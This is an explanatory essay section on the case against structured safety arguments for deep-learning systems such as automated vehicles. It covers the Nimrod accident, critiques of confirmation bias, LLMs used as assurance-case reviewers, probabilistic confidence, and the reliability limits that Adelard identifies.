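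To be authorised under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" by being able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which it can do so, much as a safety case states its operating domain. Mondaq's account of the Act's main provisions includes no duty to submit a safety case. The government could still ask for one in the detailed rules, many of which were unpublished in early 2026. Authorisation will also depend on the draft safety principles.

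The Act makes it an offence to give false or misleading information about the safety of an automated vehicle, and a named individual at the company can also be liable. A developer who submits a safety case in support of an application would therefore have a strong reason to record its limitations.

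## The case against using structured arguments for deep learning

Regulators who ask for a safety case assume that writing one makes a dangerous system easier to recognise. Some critics doubt this for any system. Others accept safety cases for reactors and railways but think deep learning provides no firm basis for the argument. Much of the criticism comes from engineers who write safety cases themselves, so it is hard to dismiss as hostility to the method.

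### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who devised STPA. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe, and she objects to that starting point. People who set out to prove a system safe tend to collect the evidence that it is and overlook the rest. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the problems she sees. In a hazard analysis such as STPA, analysts start from the harm and work out how the system could cause it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* also criticizes a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so.

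Both charges draw on the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The safety case took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

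Haddon-Cave published his review of the accident in October 2009. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his verdict that the safety case "was riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in.

The MIT Energy Initiative's text claims that the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. In the passages that Aerossurance quotes, Haddon-Cave makes the narrower point that he thought a skilfully prepared case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He also recommended that the ministry take a new approach to safety cases rather than abandon them. Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including that one.

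In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin thinks that critics misuse the term "confirmation bias". He defines it as believing something, acting on it, experiencing the world as if it were true, and ending up more convinced, and he denies that this applies to safety cases. The definition fits the Nimrod rather well, since people believed the aircraft was safe, kept flying it, and grew surer with each landing. But they believed this long before anyone began the safety case in 2001. The safety case failed to correct an existing bias, which is less serious than creating one.

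### Building doubt into the argument

In *The Next Accident Awaits*, another thread on the same list, an opponent objected that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept this in Assurance 2.0, their revised method for assurance cases. The method requires authors to search systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, answer each one, and keep both the doubt and the answer in the case. Authors can also write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. A countercase arguing that a Nimrod can catch fire in flight would have sent engineers to look for places where fuel could reach a hot pipe.

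Authors can test each item of evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. For example, a team might recheck the labels on its stop-sign images and find no errors. This result has a 95% chance if the labels are good. It might still have an 80% chance if the labellers overlooked small signs and the checkers worked from the same instructions. The result is then only 1.2 times as likely with good labels as with bad ones, so someone who began with even odds that the labels were good would move only to 54%. If new checkers with better instructions would miss the fault 5% of the time, a clean result from them would be 19 times as likely with good labels, and the same person would move to 95%.

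Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible confidence", meaning certainty that no overlooked doubt, or "defeater", would change the decision. This standard is very hard to meet for a neural network because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. A claim about a measured error rate in listed conditions comes closer to meeting it than the claim "the network recognises stop signs". A team that believes its product is safe can also invent weak defeaters and rebut them, so the method still needs reviewers who want to find faults.

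Some developers may hope to automate those reviewers' work. Researchers have proposed using language models to write assurance arguments, suggest defeaters and translate arguments into formal logic. A NASA review of this literature covered at least 42 works, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator.

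In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) used four models from 2024 and early 2025 to produce 960 reviews of four published assurance cases. They could not calculate an error rate because nobody has published a list of the defects in those cases. Instead, one member of the team scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The best combination of model and prompt averaged 1.95 overall, but no combination scored better than 2.7 on how useful its reviews were for finding reasons to doubt an argument.

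All four models sometimes missed unsupported goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash also made the opposite error in the safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers. That case uses the label G3 for two different goals, one with support and one without, and the model flagged both as unsupported. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicated labels, but a short script would find all of them every time. Their ratings of the cases agreed about as well as chance would predict (agreement scores from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect), although most ratings were so close to the middle of the scale that this statistic may exaggerate the disagreement.

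Newer models probably do better, but a model's approval of a safety case is worth little until somebody plants known faults in a set of cases and counts how many the model finds. Using models to write safety cases adds another risk. The Nimrod safety case took almost four years to produce, and a language model could write an equally bad but better-written one in an afternoon.

### Little evidence that safety cases improve safety

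Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" and warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy". All three work at the University of York, which developed GSN and AMLAS.

A key study by Rinehart and colleagues relies entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their experience. It extracts seven claims, such as that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, but does not test them. Other authors describe large projects that used safety cases successfully, but Habli and colleagues regard these accounts as little more than detailed anecdotes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment, but it tested whether the notation affects the structure of an argument, so its result could not show whether the system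 is any safer.

Graydon later derived testable hypotheses, such as that one form of argument gives a particular group more of some benefit than an alternative. Habli and colleagues object that these hypotheses leave out the type of system and the circumstances of the project, which may matter more than the form of the argument. No company will pay to assure the same aircraft twice for a comparison. Accident records don't help much either. Offshore safety cases, for instance, were introduced along with Lord Cullen's 105 other recommendations, so nobody can tell which change reduced accidents.

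A safety case that achieves nothing does harm, because it uses money that could pay for other safety work. The £400,000 spent on the Nimrod safety case, for example, could have paid for many inspections.

Defenders can reply that the critics' alternatives have no better support. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established the value of most safety activities. The usual alternative is a detailed standard that tells developers exactly what to do, but this is a weaker option for deep learning. Adelard warns that development methods vary and change so quickly that any definition of good practice may soon be out of date. A developer can at least write an argument for a technique that no standard covers yet.

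Researchers could also measure some plausible benefits without comparing accident rates. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, an engineer on a three-year railway project with 50 staff recalled that the safety case served as a record of unfinished work as people came and went. A study could count the hazards still unresolved at handover in projects with and without a safety case. A regulator currently has reasons to prefer a safety case for a learned component, but cannot claim that experiments have shown safety cases to work.

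### Putting numbers on confidence

Some researchers have tried to make the judgement more objective by calculating how much confidence to place in an argument. For example, *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) uses a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of connected statements.

In 2017, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. Proponents usually supported a technique with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, and rarely with a controlled experiment or historical data. The two researchers then constructed examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

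Combining confidence figures from the parts of an argument can mislead. Suppose an argument covers 20 hazards, and the assessor is 99% confident that the developer has controlled each one. Multiplying the figures gives 82% confidence in the whole argument. If another analyst divides each hazard into five parts, and the assessor is 99% confident about each part, the result falls to 37%, although the car is the same and the analysis is better. Averaging avoids this drop but hides gaps. If the assessor is 99% confident about 19 hazards and nobody has controlled the other, the average is still 94%.

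An assessor who sees only the final figure cannot tell which of these has happened. Numbers are much safer for a single item of evidence, such as an upper limit on a miss rate from independent tests, because they rest on few enough assumptions to check.

### No specification and no parts

Critics single out deep learning because a network has no full specification and engineers can't trace its parts to requirements. Adelard doubts that better specifications will solve this, since engineers who could state the right output for every input could probably build the function without AI.

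A claim about the inside of a network, such as "these layers find the edges of the sign correctly", has no requirement to meet. Testing cannot reliably check it either, and Adelard notes that networks have failed far from any boundary that a tester would expect. An argument broken down into such claims therefore has no support at its lowest level.

The best reply is that the argument can be divided by hazards, operating conditions and the parts of the surrounding machine, as in SACE, instead of following the structure of the network. The only claim about the network itself is that its measured error rate stays below a limit in stated conditions. Lee and colleagues describe this approach as a move from deduction towards statistical inference. The approach works for a stop-sign detector because the detector is one component among many and people can judge its output. It is harder to apply when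 a single model does the whole task.

### An argument for one model that does everything

A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving commands and a spoken or written commentary. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAISE, a method for arguing that such a model is safe, and applies it to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

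They begin with the car industry's usual hazard analysis, applied to five functions of the system and nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking, reversing and crossing a junction. To this they add "safe events", which are manoeuvres where the car ought to do as the passenger asks. The results fill in two GSN patterns. Shortened, the argument is:

- Goal: SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.
  - Context: it drives in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.
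  - Goal: It processes the information from the camera properly.
  - Goal: It rejects dangerous instructions.
    - One goal for each manoeuvre, such as rejecting them at a junction.
  - Goal: It accepts safe instructions.
    - One goal for each manoeuvre.

This shows that an author can divide an argument about a network even though nobody can take the network apart, but the division does not make the lowest goals easier to support. "Reverse a little" is a safe instruction in an empty car park but a deadly one if a child is behind the car. To reject it in that case, the model has to detect the child. The goal about reversing therefore depends on solving the whole problem of perception, as do the other eight. Since one network has to meet all nine goals, a single blind spot could make it fail several at once.

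The problem of the missing specification also arises here. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the safety of an instruction depends heavily on context, so somebody has to label instructions as safe or dangerous. By the 3/n rule, 300 error-free trials of each manoeuvre, or 2,700 in all, would put an upper bound of 1% per manoeuvre on the rate of wrongly accepted instructions. Those trials would take little effort in a simulator. But the bound would apply only to the kinds of instruction on the developers' list, and passengers will also give other kinds.

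The goal about camera information is a claim about the inside of the model, the kind of claim the critics consider unsupportable. A tester could ask the model to describe the scene, but its description may not match what determines the steering. Yu and colleagues leave robustness to ambiguous or hostile instructions, inconsistent perception and the handling of uncertainty to future work.

An assessor would worry that Yu and colleagues justify the goal of accepting safe instructions partly by the penalty points that a car would otherwise collect in the simulator. A hazard would be a better reason, for instance that a car might ignore a passenger who shouts at it to stop. An assessor would also worry that their procedure searches the system's own documents for evidence to support each of the lowest goals but has no step that searches for evidence against them, which is the habit Leveson warned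 about.

The pattern answers the part of the objection about how the argument is structured, but not the part about how it is supported. For a model that does the whole task, only tests of the whole task can provide that support.

### Reliability that nobody can show

Tests alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that some systems need, and the critics' strongest point is that deep learning removes all the other evidence that used to supplement testing. British nuclear inspectors expect the developers of a computer-based safety system to show that they followed good practice from specification to commissioning, and they expect independent assessors to examine the finished system thoroughly. Good practice prevents some faults in conventional software and finds others, so it adds confidence that testing cannot.

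Adelard explains why both are weaker for a learned component. Good practice is unsettled, and following it does not ensure that the weights reflect the designers' intentions. Independent assessors cannot follow the calculation from input to output, so they can often only test the component as a black box. Adelard concludes that it is "currently infeasible" for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. Its closing chapter claims only that nobody can show such reliability, which is all that its reasons support. It makes an exception for the simplest applications, and proofs about small controllers may fall under that exception.

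Adelard does not conclude that nuclear sites should ban AI. British law asks operators to reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and using an unreliable component can sometimes reduce the total risk. Suppose a worker who enters a contaminated room has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury on each task. A robot with a learned detector drops its load once in 1,000 tasks, but the room is sealed, so only one drop in 100 harms anyone. Using the robot would reduce the risk to 1 in 100,000. About 3,000 independent tasks without a drop would support the claimed drop rate, and conventional engineering evidence would support the claim that the sealed room prevents harm from 99 drops in 100.

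The reply works here because the effects of the error stay inside the room. Adelard therefore tells developers to look for uses where the system can tolerate or recover from a wrong output, and where neither the system nor its surroundings will change much. A car in traffic meets few of these conditions. Adelard also recommends trying out assurance methods on systems with at most limited control before moving to full autonomy.

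Bloomfield and Rushby, who support the method, reach a similar position. In 2024 they wrote that classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which they considered infeasible for machine learning. They would trust the network as little as possible and rely more on simpler guards around it, but they conceded that many guards need learned perception themselves, for example to find other vehicles. Even a simple guard needs a safe response, and the Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it did not have one. Adelard warns that a person used as the guard often serves as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors that nobody could have caught in time.

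Philip Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, and Michael Wagner offered a different reply in 2020. They accepted that developers will have to decide on deployment without enough data to be confident of the outcome. They argued that a reasonable amount of testing, rigorous engineering and a good safety culture can justify a cautious start, provided that the developer monitors the vehicles strictly and acts on what it finds. The developer then claims that the next stage exposes few people to harm if it is wrong, which is much easier to support than a claim that the car is reliable enough. But the people on the road at that stage still bear a risk that nobody has measured, and a developer under commercial pressure may be slow to stop.

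Defenders also argue that even an inadequate argument lets readers see what a safety claim depends on, whereas a company that reports only its mileage gives them little to dispute. For example, SMIRK's developers passed it on a requirement it had not met, and outsiders can find the error because the developers published the requirement and the result together. But the case contained this error even though it was complete and carefully structured. This defense also works only if outsiders can read the case, and most vehicle developers keep theirs private.

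An honest safety case for a car with no guard against a particular error would contain a goal about very rare failures without supporting evidence. GSN marks such a goal as undeveloped with a small hollow diamond. The diamond doesn't make the car safer, but a regulator who sees one under "The network almost never misses a pedestrian" has a specific reason to refuse permission.
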